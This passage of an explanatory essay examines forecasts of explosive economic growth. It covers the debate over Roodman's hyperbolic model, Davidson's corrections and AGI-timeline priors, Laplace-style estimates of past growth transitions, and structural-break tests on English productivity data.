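Roodman's main objection is that Garfinkel tested too narrow a claim. Any positive B implies that growth reaches infinity at a finite date, so evidence against a B of 1 does not rule out acceleration. Garfinkel called this "a completely valid criticism" and explained that he had begun by testing B = 1 and never fully rewrote the essay. The objection weakens his radiocarbon argument most, because he judged those graphs mainly against a B of 1, and a curve with a B of 0.5 bends much less.

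Roodman also argues that determining which curve fits better requires specifying how the errors behave. If every gap between curve and data can count as error, then any curve fits. Statisticians usually require errors to be independent. An S-curve that levels off in 1950 would violate this requirement, because actual population would be above the curve in every later year.

Garfinkel accepted this too and proposed a standard. He would count the record as consistent with the hyperbolic view if accurate data for 5000 BCE to 1700 and a realistic model of random shocks gave a B not significantly below 0.5. His own regression does not settle the question even by that standard, because it used poor data, assumed normally distributed errors, and put the upper limit for B at about 0.5.

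Roodman's own tests showed that the smooth model's errors are not independent either. But he points out that neither Garfinkel nor Hanson specified an error model that would allow the same tests of a stepwise curve. Christiano predicts, but does not show, that Roodman's equation would beat a stepwise model on China's population history, the one series he thinks could be informative on its own. Roodman also knows of no simple equation that produces jumps from the state of the economy. Hanson's sum of exponentials, taken literally, implies that the seeds of industry were already growing two million years ago.

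### What jumps imply for a forecast

If growth moves in jumps, there is much less reason to accept Roodman's median date of 2047. That date depends on a rule linking growth to the size of the economy, and a steady growth rate between jumps doesn't indicate when the next jump will come. Garfinkel suspects that extrapolating a hyperbola from a recent rise in a growth rate is usually a mistake, because such rises are more often one-off changes.

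Even if growth moved in jumps, another acceleration may still be likely. Garfinkel suggests asking how likely a growth rate that has jumped twice is to jump at least once more. He thinks the answer should be above 50%, depending on the prior, though below the near-certainty of the hyperbolic models. This is the chance of a jump at any time in the future. Davidson's "ignorance story" is similar but vaguer. It holds that growth has risen substantially before, so without a better understanding of why, nobody should rule out another rise.

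The next change could also be a slowdown. Roodman gives significant weight to the possibility that all the jumps are in the past. Another commenter suggested that the supply of transformative inventions is finite and that people made most of them in the last 200 years. If so, growth would fade and the whole record would form an S-curve.

Another jump could be at least as extreme as a smooth explosion. Hanson projects that the economy could double every two weeks, a rate Roodman's curve reaches only shortly before the date when it goes to infinity. Karnofsky, in *A note on historical economic growth*, therefore concludes that replacing smooth acceleration with separate modes would make his case for explosive growth this century somewhat weaker but leave its conclusions about right. That conclusion relies on Hanson's extrapolation from very few past jumps. Christiano relies less on history.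 He takes only a "maybe, maybe not" from the long-run record, which is enough to stop him assuming that the future will resemble the recent past, and bases the rest of his case on current technology.

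## Davidson's corrections for current growth and falling fertility

Davidson, a colleague of Roodman's at Open Philanthropy, gave two reasons to doubt the date predicted by Roodman's smooth curve, both of which would remain even if the ancient data were perfect. First, the fitted equation starts from a growth rate about twice the actual one, and correcting this delays the forecast by about forty years. Second, the equation assumes that more output leads to more people, which stopped being true in rich countries around 1880. This second problem is more serious, because it removes the main reason to expect growth to keep accelerating.

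### A forecast that starts from 7%

In Roodman's equation, expected growth depends only on the level of output, so the median forecast for 2020 was 7%, even though growth had averaged about 3.5% for two decades. The equation's random shocks are independent, so it treats the slow growth of those decades as bad luck and forecasts an immediate return to the curve. If the slowdown has a lasting cause, some of it should carry over into the forecast.

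Treating shocks as independent also makes the forecast look too certain, because independent shocks largely cancel out over twenty years, while a lasting cause pushes growth in the same direction throughout. Davidson puts the model's median for the first year of explosive growth at 2043, with an 80% range of only 2034 to 2065.

The starting rate matters so much because the slow part of a hyperbola takes the longest. On a smooth curve, the number of years it takes growth to rise from a rate g to 30% is

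(1/B) × (1/g − 1/0.30)

With Roodman's B of 0.55, the growth rate takes 26 years to double from 3.5% to 7%, but only 13 more to reach 14%. A forecast that starts at 7% omits the first 26 years.

Davidson also tried forcing growth in 2020 to a chosen rate. His medians are close to what the formula gives:

| Growth in 2020 | Smooth curve reaches 30% | Davidson's median |
|---|---|---|
| 7% (Roodman's model) | 2040 | 2043 |
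| 3.5% | 2066 | about 2075 |
| 2% | 2105 | 2110 or later |

The 2% rate is roughly that of the richest countries, so 3.5% better represents the world as a whole. Growth since then has not brought the date closer. Restarting the formula from the IMF's 3.5% for 2025 gives 2071, or 2086 with the 2.7% in the World Bank text at NL4WorldBank, which gives less weight to poorer countries.

### Drawing future growth from past changes

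A more systematic correction is what Davidson calls the "growth differences" or "growth multiplier" model. It keeps Roodman's data and the idea that growth tends to change as output rises, but it starts from the current growth rate. It works like this:

1. Divide the GWP record into periods in which output grows by the same factor. Davidson prefers a factor of 1.6, but 2 is easier to follow. Output doubled between 1977 and 2000, and again between 2000 and 2019.
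2. Calculate average growth in each period. For these two, it was about 3.1% and 3.7%.
3. Divide each period's growth rate by the previous one to get a "growth multiplier", which here is 1.19. Over the whole record, growth rose by about 40% on average each time output doubled, a multiplier of 1.4.
4. Pick one of the past multipliers at random and multiply the latest growth rate by it.
5. Calculate how long output takes to double at the new rate, move the date forward by that much, and pick again.

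Many such simulations give a probability distribution for the year in which growth first passes 30%. Here is one imaginary run, starting from 3.7% in 2019:

| Multiplier drawn | New growth rate | Years for output to double | Period ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 5.6% | 12.8 | 2032 |
| 0.7 | 3.9% | 18.2 | 2050 |
| 1.2 | 4.7% | 15.2 | 2065 |
| 2.0 | 9.3% | 7.8 | 2073 |
| 1.6 | 14.9% | 5.0 | 2078 |
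| 1.4 | 20.9% | 3.7 | 2082 |
| 1.5 | 31.3% | – | – |

The unlucky draw of 0.7 lowers every later growth rate, because each rate is a multiple of the one before. In Roodman's model, a bad period affects later growth only by lowering output.

| Model | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roodman | 2034 | 2043 | 2065 |
| Growth differences, all periods equally likely | 2035 | 2082 | 2870 |
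| Growth differences, recent periods more likely | 2036 | 2093 | never |

The late end of the range moves by centuries, but the early end hardly moves because a few high multipliers in a row can still produce explosive growth within twenty years.

The last row is Davidson's preferred version. It multiplies the weight of a past observation by 0.9 for each halving of output, so an observation from 1940 gets 73% of the weight of one from 2000, and one from 3000 BCE gets 23%. A factor of 0.8 would move the median to 2130, and a factor of 0.7 would move it to 2274. Davidson considers factors of 0.8 or lower unreasonable because they base a long forecast mostly on the last fifty years. But anyone who thinks, as he does, that falling fertility changed how growth works has a good reason to discount the earlier data heavily. He concedes that his choice may be "an unhappy compromise".

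The preferred version gives about a 15% chance that growth never becomes explosive. This chance comes entirely from an unusual feature of the simulation, which returns each multiplier it draws to the pool as if it had really happened, so a run of low draws makes further low draws more likely. Without this feature, the chance falls to zero, while the median year moves only from 2093 to 2090.

A more important choice is to measure changes in growth as ratios rather than absolute differences. Growth has risen from almost nothing to 3.7% over about fifteen doublings of output since 5000 BCE, an average gain of about a quarter of a percentage point per doubling. At that rate, reaching 30% would take about a hundred more doublings and over five hundred years. Davidson acknowledges that using absolute differences would greatly delay explosive growth. He uses ratios because Roodman's equation implies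 them, so the acceleration in his corrected forecast comes from Roodman's model.

Davidson thinks the model overcorrects by never letting growth drift back towards the long-run curve, since he expects some return. He suggests a compromise in which the effect of each shock fades gradually, but did not build it. If AI comes to replace workers very effectively, he would trust a forecast somewhere between the two models, though he does not consider any model a reliable guide to growth in that case.

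### Starting the record later

Davidson refitted both models to series that begin at later dates. These are the median years for explosive growth, with recent periods more likely in the growth-differences model:

| Data start in | Roodman's model | Growth differences |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE | 2043 | 2093 |
| 2000 BCE | 2046 | 2090 |
| 1 CE | 2051 | 2092 |
| 1000 | 2091 | 2082 |
| 1300 | 2098 | 2089 |
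| 1600 | 2171 | 2117 |
| 1800 | 2213 | 2302 |

The chance of explosive growth by 2100 stays above 50% only if the data start in 1300 or earlier. This cutoff is uncertain because Roodman's model fits the three shortest series badly, and Davidson warns that small changes to the data or the fitting method could move the dates it predicts by decades.

A forecaster can also use only data from before industrialization to test whether growth was already accelerating. Fitted to 10,000 BCE–1600, Roodman's equation gives a B of 0.18 and a median explosion date of 2951. This B is clearly above zero, which counts against constant growth, but the acceleration is far too weak to produce an explosion this century. Moving the start to 5000 BCE raises B to 0.50. The farming-era data are therefore consistent with either weak or strong acceleration, depending on whether the forecaster includes the first five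 millennia, which are the least certain.

### Why the acceleration stopped

Growth has slowed before and recovered, as it did after the first millennium CE. The recent slowdown is unusual because the economy has grown so much during it. Output rose only 1.7-fold between 200 BCE and 1000 CE, but it has risen 5.4-fold since 1970. On a curve whose growth rate depends on output, that increase should have more than doubled the growth rate.

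The theory has more trouble explaining the richest countries. Their growth has not accelerated for about 120 years, even though their economies grew roughly 10- to 15-fold and the share of resources they spent on research rose. In Roodman's series for French income per person, every observation after 1870 falls below the median forecast. Davidson takes this as a sign of structural change, not just a long run of bad luck.

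His explanation is the demographic transition, which broke the loop in Kremer's theory where ideas raise output, output supports a larger population, and a larger population produces more ideas. Around 1880, families in the richer countries began having fewer children even as their incomes rose. New ideas now made people richer and better educated, but population stopped being an accumulable input, meaning one whose quantity rises with output. Capital and technology still accumulated, but in Davidson's account they were not enough on their own to keep growth accelerating. Advanced AI might restore the loop if it could do the work that additional people would have done.

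This explanation fits the richest countries better than the world as a whole. World population growth did not peak until the 1960s, more than eighty years after the date Davidson gives for the transition, and GWP growth also kept rising until about 1960. Davidson attributes the later rise in GWP growth to poorer countries catching up. That is reasonable, but it means at least two processes were involved in the end of the world's acceleration, and fertility in the rich countries explains only one.

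Perhaps acceleration ended simply because ideas became harder to find. Kremer's formula provides a way to check, since it gives B from three quantities: the effect of extra researchers, the effect of existing technology on further invention (φ), and the importance of land. Davidson uses an estimate by Bloom and colleagues, who put φ at −2.1 for 20th-century America, assuming that twice as many researchers produce twice as much progress. That is a steep decline in returns, and it implies

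B = 1 − 3.1 × (land's share of output)

If land's share is 10%, B is 0.69 and growth still accelerates as long as population responds to output. If the share is one-third, which Kremer treated as a high estimate, B is about −0.03 and growth does not accelerate. Davidson's conclusion that the increasing difficulty of finding ideas would not have ended the acceleration on its own therefore holds for most plausible values, but not all.

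Davidson also asks the opposite question, whether falling fertility was enough to end the acceleration. The analysis uses a simplified version of Roodman's multi-input model, in which research uses output instead of labour and a separate parameter measures how returns to research change. If population grows at a rate set outside the model and capital's share is 40%, growth is steady only when that parameter is below −0.67. Roodman's estimate from data since 10,000 BCE is 0.2, which implies that growth should have kept accelerating even after fertility fell. The estimate is −1.3 with data since 1000 CE and about −3 with the American research data. Davidson rejects 0.2 for the modern period partly because growth has not accelerated. This is somewhat circular, but the American data independently support rejecting that value.

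### Steady growth from a growing number of researchers

World population has doubled since the early 1970s, but growth has not accelerated. Semi-endogenous growth theory predicts this lack of acceleration, which seems to contradict the claim that more people mean faster progress. In this theory, which Charles Jones introduced in 1995, technology comes from research inside the economy, but each further 1% improvement takes more research than the last. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) notes that several recent models of self-improving AI start from this theory.

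If L is the number of researchers and A is the level of technology, then

growth rate of technology = δ·L^λ / A^(1−φ)

where δ is a constant, λ measures how much extra researchers add, and φ is below 1. More researchers raise the growth rate, and more advanced technology lowers it. The rate stays constant when the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast. If the number of researchers grows at a rate n, this happens when

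growth rate of technology = λn / (1−φ)

The economy tends to return to this rate. If technology grows faster, ideas get harder to find faster than the number of researchers grows, so progress slows. If technology grows more slowly, the extra researchers more than make up for the added difficulty, so progress speeds up. With Bloom's figures of λ = 1 and 1−φ = 3.1, a research workforce growing by 4% a year produces technology growth of about 1.3% a year. If the workforce grows by 1% a year, technology growth falls to 0.3%, and if the workforce stops growing, technology growth declines towards zero.

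Semi-endogenous theory explains steady growth without requiring φ to take one exact value. Several rival theories require φ to be exactly 1, so that the benefit of building on earlier ideas cancels out the loss of the easy discoveries. Davidson compares this to giving one tennis player a broken arm and the opponent a broken leg, then expecting an even match. Semi-endogenous theory does require the number of researchers to grow at a roughly constant percentage rate, as it did for much of the 20th century.

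The theory still has to explain why American population growth fell a great deal without a matching fall in income growth, an objection Roodman raises. Davidson replies that the research workforce grew for other reasons. He cites estimates by John Fernald and Charles Jones that the rising share of people doing research accounts for 58% of growth since 1950, and better education for another 20%. More countries also reached the frontier and contributed ideas. Davidson admits that the theory is hard to test against 20th-century data because so many other things changed at the same time.

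The theory predicts that growth in income per person will slow this century, rather than explode or stay at 2%, because the share of people doing research cannot rise above 100% and the UN expects population growth to slow. One projection that Davidson cites puts growth in income per person at an average of 0.45% a year to 2100, even without counting slower population growth.

Davidson is about 75% confident that this kind of theory explains recent steady growth. The main alternative he considers is a 2020 model by the economist Pietro Peretto, in which returns to research rise with technology but new firms keep entering and spread the research more thinly. Profits attract just enough firms to hold growth steady. Davidson doubts this model, partly because it implies that banning new firms would send output to infinity. He still gives roughly a one-in-four chance that frontier income keeps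 growing at about 2% a year until 2100.

### Industrialization as a single change

Most economists writing about very long-run growth emphasize a structural change around the industrial revolution instead of a feedback loop. Davidson's example is a 2002 model by Gary Hansen and Edward Prescott, in which everyone at first uses production methods that need a lot of land. Land is fixed, so each extra worker adds less output than the one before. Technology improves slowly in the background until methods that need much less land become profitable. Firms switch to them, land limits output less, and growth rises to a new rate.

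In this account, the rise in growth was a one-off structural change, and growth has been steady since then because that change is complete, not because a feedback loop stopped. AI also has a smaller role in this account. Replacing workers with machines would not revive an old process of acceleration, though it might cause another structural change.

The two explanations can be combined. A 2001 model by Charles Jones includes the feedback loop and the fall in fertility, but it matches the sudden rise in living standards better when Jones adds changes in institutions that let inventors keep more of what they earn. Davidson also thinks both mechanisms mattered. He cites Kremer's comparison of regions cut off by the sea as evidence for the loop, and the speed of the industrial revolution, which Roodman's equation failed to predict, as evidence for a structural change. He thinks the loop is probably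 important, but says he did not spend much time comparing the two.

### From ignorance to a probability

Someone who trusts neither explanation should adopt what Davidson calls the "ignorance story" and give some weight to continued steady growth, some to an explosion, and some to another path. To rule out an explosion, they would need a positive reason to reject every theory that allows one. This argument is a good reason to avoid overconfidence, but it doesn't imply a date or a particular probability for an explosion.

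Davidson's headline figure is a probability of at least 10% that AI drives explosive growth this century. He gets it by multiplying two lower bounds: more than 30% that sufficiently capable AI arrives in time, and more than one-third that it then causes explosive growth. His central estimate is higher, at about 30% in the full report and 25% in Open Philanthropy's plain-language summary. The full report builds it up as follows:

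| Step | Probability | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| AI can do any job that a top worker could do remotely, by 2080 | 45% | Mostly a colleague's estimate of future computing power, plus surveys of AI researchers and historical analogies |
| Such AI tends to produce explosive growth | 80% | Growth theories, and how well they fit the past |
| No unforeseen bottleneck prevents it | 75% | Judgement |
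| All three | about 27% | |
| Explosive growth without such AI | 2% of the remaining 55%, or about 1% | Historical precedent |

The historical record matters mainly in the second row. Davidson puts 80% on theories in which ideas drive growth, because they account for both the long acceleration and the recent steadiness. He raises this to 90% because some other theories also predict an explosion if machines replace workers, and cuts it back to 80% in case no existing theory applies to such an economy. The data do not fully determine these numbers. He says he did very little research on bottlenecks. The 45% is a forecast about AI, made in 2021, that does not come from growth data. The calculation does not use the dates from the curve-fitting, which range from 2043 to 2093.

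Davidson says that on another day he might put the probability of explosive growth anywhere from 15% to 60%. The economists in a 2018 survey he cites apparently considered it far less likely than he does. He also gives about a 40% chance that growth in world income per person will fall below 1.5% a year, so he considers a slowdown more likely than explosive growth.

Davidson relies little on precedent alone, as the last row of the table shows. If advanced AI isn't developed, he gives a 2% chance that something else causes an explosion by 2100, though he says 5% to 10% would also be reasonable. Using 10% would raise his total probability by only about four percentage points.

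## Counting past transitions as rare events

Davidson's 2% chance of an explosion without advanced AI was a judgement based on precedent. The simplest way to calculate such a number is to treat the farming and industrial transitions as two occurrences of a random event, estimate how often it occurs, and project that rate forward. This method needs no growth theory and very little data, but the resulting chance of another transition by 2100 ranges from about 1% to more than half, depending on whether the forecaster measures the past in calendar years, doublings of output or total years of human life.

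### From Laplace's rule to a rate

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if they know only that it has risen every day so far. His rule of succession assumes that every trial has the same unknown chance of success, and that all values of this chance are equally likely beforehand. After S successes in n trials, the probability that the next trial succeeds is

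(S + 1) / (n + 2)

It is as if the forecaster had already seen one extra success and one extra failure.

Laplace's rule is awkward to apply to history because time isn't divided into separate trials. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, imagine a region that has had no earthquake for ten years. If the decade counts as one trial, the chance of another decade without an earthquake is 2/3. If it counts as ten one-year trials, the chance is 11/21, or 52%, although the evidence is the same.

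They avoid the problem by using a Poisson process, in which events arrive independently at a constant rate λ. The chance of no event in a period of length t is then e^(−λt). Since nobody knows λ, they average over all its possible values, using a prior proportional to 1/λ, which stays the same whether time is in days or centuries. After S events in a period of length T, the chance of no event in the next t is

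∫ e^(−λt) × [T^S λ^(S−1) e^(−λT) / Γ(S)] dλ = (1 + t/T)^(−S)

The expression in square brackets is the updated distribution for λ, and Γ(S) is a constant that makes its total probability 1.

Sevilla and Erdil recommend two adjustments to S. If the forecaster chose to start the period at an event, that event was certain to be in the sample and carries no information, so they subtract one from S. They also add one imaginary event, much like Laplace's extra success, so that the formula still works when the count is zero. A record that starts with the arrival of farming needs both adjustments, which cancel out, so the exponent for two transitions stays at 2.

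### Three clocks

The calculations below are illustrations, not published forecasts. They give the chance of at least one more transition between 2026 and 2100.

Measured in calendar time, there have been two transitions in about 12,000 years, or an average of one every 6,000 years. The 74 years to 2100 are about 1.2% of that interval, so the chance of another transition by then is about 1.2%. Averaging over possible rates barely changes this estimate.

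Transitions can be counted per doubling of output instead of per year. GWP rose from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE to $73.6 trillion in 2019, which is 15.5 doublings, and has grown by another 0.3 of a doubling since. At 3% annual growth, it will double about 3.2 more times by 2100. Two transitions in 15.8 doublings imply an expected 0.4 transitions in the next 3.2, and a 33% chance of at least one. The averaged formula gives 31%.

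A third clock counts person-years, the total years lived by everyone. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, weights each year by world population and finds that the period from 5000 BCE to 1956 is equivalent to 168 years at the average population of 1956–2020, which was about 5.2 billion. Including the years before and after that period, people have lived roughly 1.27 trillion years since 10,000 BCE. If population averages 9.7 billion until 2100, in line with the UN's projected peak of 10.3 billion, they will live another 0.72 trillion. The chance of another transition by 2100 is then 68%, or 59% with the averaged formula.

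The calendar clock implausibly assumes that a year in 8000 BCE, with a few million people alive, was as likely to start a transition as a year today. The human-years clock gives every person the same chance of contributing to a transition, much as Kremer's theory does for inventions, but it probably overstates today's chance of a transition if ideas have become harder to find. The doublings clock makes the annual chance proportional to the growth rate, so the chance is about 40 times higher now than when growth was 0.07% a year. Hanson also counted doublings, but he expected each mode to last for a certain number of them, whereas in a Poisson process the chance of a transition during the next doubling doesn't depend on how many have passed since the last transition.

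Measuring time in doublings of the economy also requires a growth forecast in order to forecast growth. Open Philanthropy's summary of Davidson's growth report gives a probability of at least 25% that the world economy will be doubling only about every 50 years by 2100. If growth slowed to that pace immediately, the economy would double only 1.5 times by 2100, and the chance of another transition would fall from 31% to 16%.

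### Which events to count

Forecasters can also disagree about the list of events. Roodman describes two older lists. In 1960 Deevey drew the history of population as three waves, for toolmaking, farming and industry. In 1947 François Meyer had picked out four upswings in human development, in 4500 BCE, 550 BCE, 1100 and 1750. This table applies the averaged formula to each list, starting the record at the earliest event:

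| Events counted | Record starts | Calendar years | Output doublings | Human years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry only | 1820 | 26% | 31% | 55% |
| Farming and industry | 10,000 BCE | 1.2% | 31% | 59% |
| Toolmaking, farming and industry | 1 million BCE | 0.02% | 35% | 58% |
| Meyer's four upswings | 4500 BCE | 4% | 53% | 84% |

In the first three rows, the calendar estimate varies more than a thousandfold while the other two barely change, because each older transition adds an enormous number of years to the record but only a modest number of doublings or human lives.

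The spacing of the transitions is evidence against a constant rate per calendar year. If transitions had arrived at such a rate since toolmaking, farming would have been equally likely to begin at any time between toolmaking and industry. The chance that it would begin in the last 12,000 years of that million-year span is only about 1.2%. The spacing is unremarkable when measured in doublings, with 5 from the start of the series to farming and 9 from farming to industry. But that comparison relies on two gaps and on Deevey's guesses about prehistoric population.

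All the estimates are higher with Meyer's list than with farming and industry alone. The gaps between the transitions on the list also shrink, from about 3,950 years to 1,650 and then 650, so these transitions don't seem to occur at a constant rate per year either.

The choice of prior affects the estimate about as much as the choice of which transitions to count. If the record still starts in 10,000 BCE, removing the imaginary event lowers the exponent for two transitions from 2 to 1 and the estimate on the doublings clock from 31% to 17%. Treating 10,000 BCE as just a convenient starting date, so that farming counts as evidence, instead raises the exponent to 3 and the estimate to 42%. With the original adjustments, counting one, three or four transitions instead of two gives estimates of 17%, 42% and 52%.

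Estimates from different priors would differ much less with more data, but world growth has had too few transitions to provide it. Sevilla and Erdil, for example, estimate the chance that Chile will have an earthquake of magnitude 8 or more before 2030. With three past earthquakes, their prior gives 62% and Laplace's rule, applied month by month, gives 76%. With fourteen, their prior gives 56% and an annual version of Laplace's rule gives about 60%.

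Slowdowns could count as events too. Roodman's series has one in the first millennium CE and another after 1973. Adding them to the farming and industrial transitions makes four changes, which implies a 52% chance of at least one more by 2100 on the doublings clock. If the next change is equally likely to be an acceleration or a slowdown, there is a 26% chance that it comes by 2100 and is an acceleration. The four changes are hardly independent, though. For example, part of the slowdown after 1973 was the end of an unusually fast postwar recovery.

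### Davidson's semi-informative priors

Davidson's 2021 report on AI timelines is the most developed use of this kind of reasoning, though it forecasts a technology instead of a growth rate. It estimates when someone will build artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. Davidson imagines a forecaster who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and has since learned only how much effort went into the field and that it has not yet produced AGI.

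The unmodified Laplace rule treats 1956–2020 as 64 failed trials, which gives a 1/66 chance of success in the next year and a 20% chance by 2036. But applied in 1956, the same rule would have given a 50% chance of success in the first year and 91% within ten years. Davidson concludes that the rule gives far too high a chance of success for ambitious research, and that this also inflates the forecast for 2036.

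His solution is to choose the chance of success in the first trial, 1/N, from outside evidence. After n failures, the chance for the next trial is

1 / (N + n/v)

where v is the number of imaginary successes and sets how quickly failure lowers the estimate. Davidson mostly uses v = 1. Starting from 1/300, 64 failures lower the annual chance only to 1/364, which gives about 4% by 2036. Starting from 1/2, they lower it to 1/66. Decades of failure therefore count heavily against an optimist but do little to change a sceptic's mind.

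Davidson uses four reference classes to choose the starting value:

| Reference class | Chance of success in the first year | Davidson's view of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious research field tries to build | Above 1/3,000; cautious estimate 1/300, optimistic 1/50 | Most informative |
| Transformative technologies that researchers were pursuing in 2020 | Below 1/100, perhaps below 1/300 | Weakly informative |
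| Developments that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat informative |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least informative |

The estimates for ambitious technologies are based on 11 successful research efforts, which took a median of 75 years. Davidson lowers the cautious estimate because a list of successes leaves out the failures. The limit for technologies under development in 2020 serves as a check on the method, because a chance that looks modest for one technology could imply implausibly many breakthroughs when applied to ten.

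The class of transformative developments is the one most like growth transitions. Davidson assumes that two such developments have occurred, and that the chance of another in any year is proportional to that year's technological progress. This gives a chance of about 1/130 a year, compared with 1/6,000 if every calendar year is given the same chance. If the chance stayed at 1/130, the probability of another such development by 2100 would be 44%, which is between the estimates from output doublings and human years. Davidson uses the figure only as an upper limit for AGI, because the next transformative development might be something else.

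He then tries different clocks. A trial can be a calendar year, a 1% increase in all the researcher-years ever spent on AI, or a 1% increase in the most computing power used to develop a single system. These are his probabilities of AGI by 2036:

| Clock | Low | Central | High | High, with a later start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| Researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
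| Computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

Trials measured by research effort accumulate quickly because Davidson estimates that AI research grows about 11% a year, compared with 4.3% for American research as a whole. Trials measured by computing accumulate even faster. Starting the count in about 2000, when a very large project could first afford a computer as powerful as the brain, removes most of the failed trials and raises the high estimates further.

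Averaging over clocks and starting dates, and allowing some probability that AGI is impossible, Davidson estimates an 8% probability of AGI by 2036 (range 1% to 18%) and 20% by 2100 (range 5% to 35%). If there is no AGI by 2025, the central estimate for 2036 falls to 4.6%. The framework deliberately ignores what AI systems can do, so it counts each year without AGI as a failure, no matter how much AI improved that year. It is therefore a starting point for a forecast, and is now a poor substitute for examining the systems.

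A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines* calls the approach useless because research has no clear "first trial", so the probability of one succeeding is meaningless. Davidson avoids part of this objection. He mostly chooses the chance of success over the first 50 or 100 years and works backwards, so dividing the time into months instead of years doesn't change the forecast. But he still has to choose that chance, and he says his arguments for it are all fairly weak.

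### Events chosen in hindsight

Historians single out farming and industry because these changed so much. It would be fairer to choose a counting rule before looking at the record. One such rule is to count every tenfold rise in the growth rate. Growth reaching 0.03%, 0.3% and 3% a year then makes three events since 5000 BCE, and the doublings clock gives a 43% chance of another by 2100, which would be explosive growth of 30% a year. Counting only hundredfold rises leaves two events and a 31% chance of another by 2100, but that one would be growth of 300% a year. The estimate therefore means little unless readers know how large a change it covers.

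A forecaster estimating the chance of a lasting acceleration is right to leave out false starts. But if growth accelerated in 2090, nobody in 2100 could be sure that the acceleration should be counted as lasting.

Without farming and industry, there would probably be no economists to count past transitions, so anyone who studies them will find some, however rare they are. By Sevilla and Erdil's logic, an event that was certain to be in the sample carries no information. If that applies to industry as well as farming, only the imaginary event is left, and the doublings clock gives 17% instead of 31%. This probably goes too far, because the dates of the transitions still carry some information, but past transitions are weaker evidence of a high rate than they seem.

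A commenter on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* makes an argument about observers in the opposite direction. If the number of people interested in AI timing grows exponentially until AGI arrives, half of them will live within the last doubling, so a typical one should expect AGI soon. The argument depends on treating a forecaster as a random draw from everyone who will ever ask when AGI will arrive. It also depends on interest growing until AGI arrives, when it could equally well peak and fade long before then.

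## Statistical tests for breaks in English and American productivity

Econometricians can estimate the dates of past transitions from data, instead of taking them from historians, and can measure how uncertain those dates are. Their methods need long and fairly accurate series, which exist for England since the 13th century and the United States since 1947 but not for world output in the farming era.

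### Breaks at unknown dates

A structural break is a date at which the parameters of a statistical model change. In the simplest case, growth fluctuates around one average before the break and around another after it. Bai and Perron (2003), in *Computation and analysis of multiple structural change models*, give a standard method for finding several breaks at once:

1. Choose the number of breaks and the shortest period allowed between them.
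2. For every possible period, calculate average growth and add up the squared deviations from that average.
3. Find the set of periods that covers the whole record with the smallest total.
4. Test whether the breaks reduce the total by more than noise alone would.

Step 3 is manageable because the computer can combine results for individual periods. A century of annual data has about 3.8 million ways to place four breaks, but only 5,050 possible periods.

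Step 4 needs a stricter test than usual because a researcher who tries every date and keeps the most striking one will find what looks like a break even in pure noise. The usual solution, which Richard Quandt suggested in 1960, is to compare the largest test result across all dates with the largest results that would arise by chance if there were no break.

*Structural Breaks in Time Series* (Casini and Perron, 2018) reviews what these methods assume. The noise can vary in size and one year's noise can affect the next, but in the standard version these effects must fade over time. The minimum length between breaks can be short, but it always prevents the method from finding a break in the most recent years. If the minimum is 10% of an 80-year record, those are the last eight years, which a forecaster most wants to examine. For small breaks, the usual confidence intervals for the dates are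 too narrow, and a more reliable kind sometimes covers the entire record.

### Switching between regimes

Bai and Perron's method estimates a new average growth rate after each break. In a regime-switching model, growth instead moves at random between a few states, with probabilities estimated from the data. The economist James Hamilton popularized this approach in 1989 with a model of American output that had one state for expansions and one for recessions. *Bayesian Autoregressive Online Change-Point Detection with Time-Varying Parameters* (2024) explains that Hamilton's model also lets growth depend on its four previous values and that its parameters are estimated from the complete dataset.

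Nobody observes the state directly, so the model updates a probability each period. Suppose that growth averages 1.3% a year in the slow state and 3.0% in the fast one, that yearly noise has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, and that the economy has a 5% chance of switching each year. If the probability of the fast state was 20% last year, the calculation goes like this:

1. Allow for a switch. The probability becomes 0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.05, or 23%.
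2. Compare the new figure with both states. Growth of 3% is 1.44 times as likely in the fast state as in the slow one.
3. Multiply the odds by that ratio. The probability rises to 30%.

A second year of 3% growth raises the probability to 40%, and a third raises it to 50%. Later data can change all these probabilities, so a chart drawn years afterwards looks much more decisive than anything available at the time.

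The model sets no minimum length for a regime, though a 5% annual chance of switching implies an average length of 20 years. The modeller chooses the number of regimes, usually two, and the software package *MSTest* (2024) provides specialised tests that can help with that choice. A few extreme observations can dominate the estimates. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) reproduces Hamilton's results on the original data but finds less distinct states with updated data. When the data include 2020, the pandemic slump is so extreme that the model no longer identifies any other recession.

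### When English productivity began to grow

In *When Did Growth Begin?*, Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021) estimate English productivity from 1250 to 1870 using decade averages of two series, the real wages of unskilled building workers and population. They consider these series among the best measured over so long a period. The population data before 1540 come from village and manor records and tithing payments.

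Their starting point is the wage that employers would pay in an economy with a fixed amount of land:

W = (1 − α)·A·(Z/L)^α

Here W is the real wage, A is productivity, Z is land and L is the number of workers. The exponent α determines how far wages fall as more people work the same land. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

log A = log W + α·log L + constant

so wages and population are enough to calculate changes in productivity once α is known.

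The Black Death can be used to estimate α because it changed the population for reasons unrelated to productivity. Comparing wages and population in the 1340s and 1360s gives an α of 0.70, which means that halving the population raises wages by 62%. England seems to have moved along this curve relating wages to population for three centuries. Between 1300 and 1450 its population halved and wages rose, then the population recovered and wages fell. By 1630 both were almost exactly where they had been in 1300, so productivity cannot have grown much in between. During the 17th century, wages and population began to rise together.

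Bouscasse and colleagues dated the change using a model in which average productivity growth shifts twice. They fixed the second shift in 1810, for the industrial revolution, and estimated the decade of the first from the data, allowing any between 1550 and 1800. The most likely date is 1600. In the simplest version of the model, the probability that the first shift came before 1640 is 60%, and before 1680 it is 73%.

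They conclude that growth began before the Civil War of the 1640s and the Glorious Revolution of 1688, so the political reforms that followed cannot have started it. The evidence supports this only moderately. The odds that growth began first are three to two for the Civil War and a little under three to one for the Glorious Revolution, although the more complex versions of the model also favour a break in 1600.

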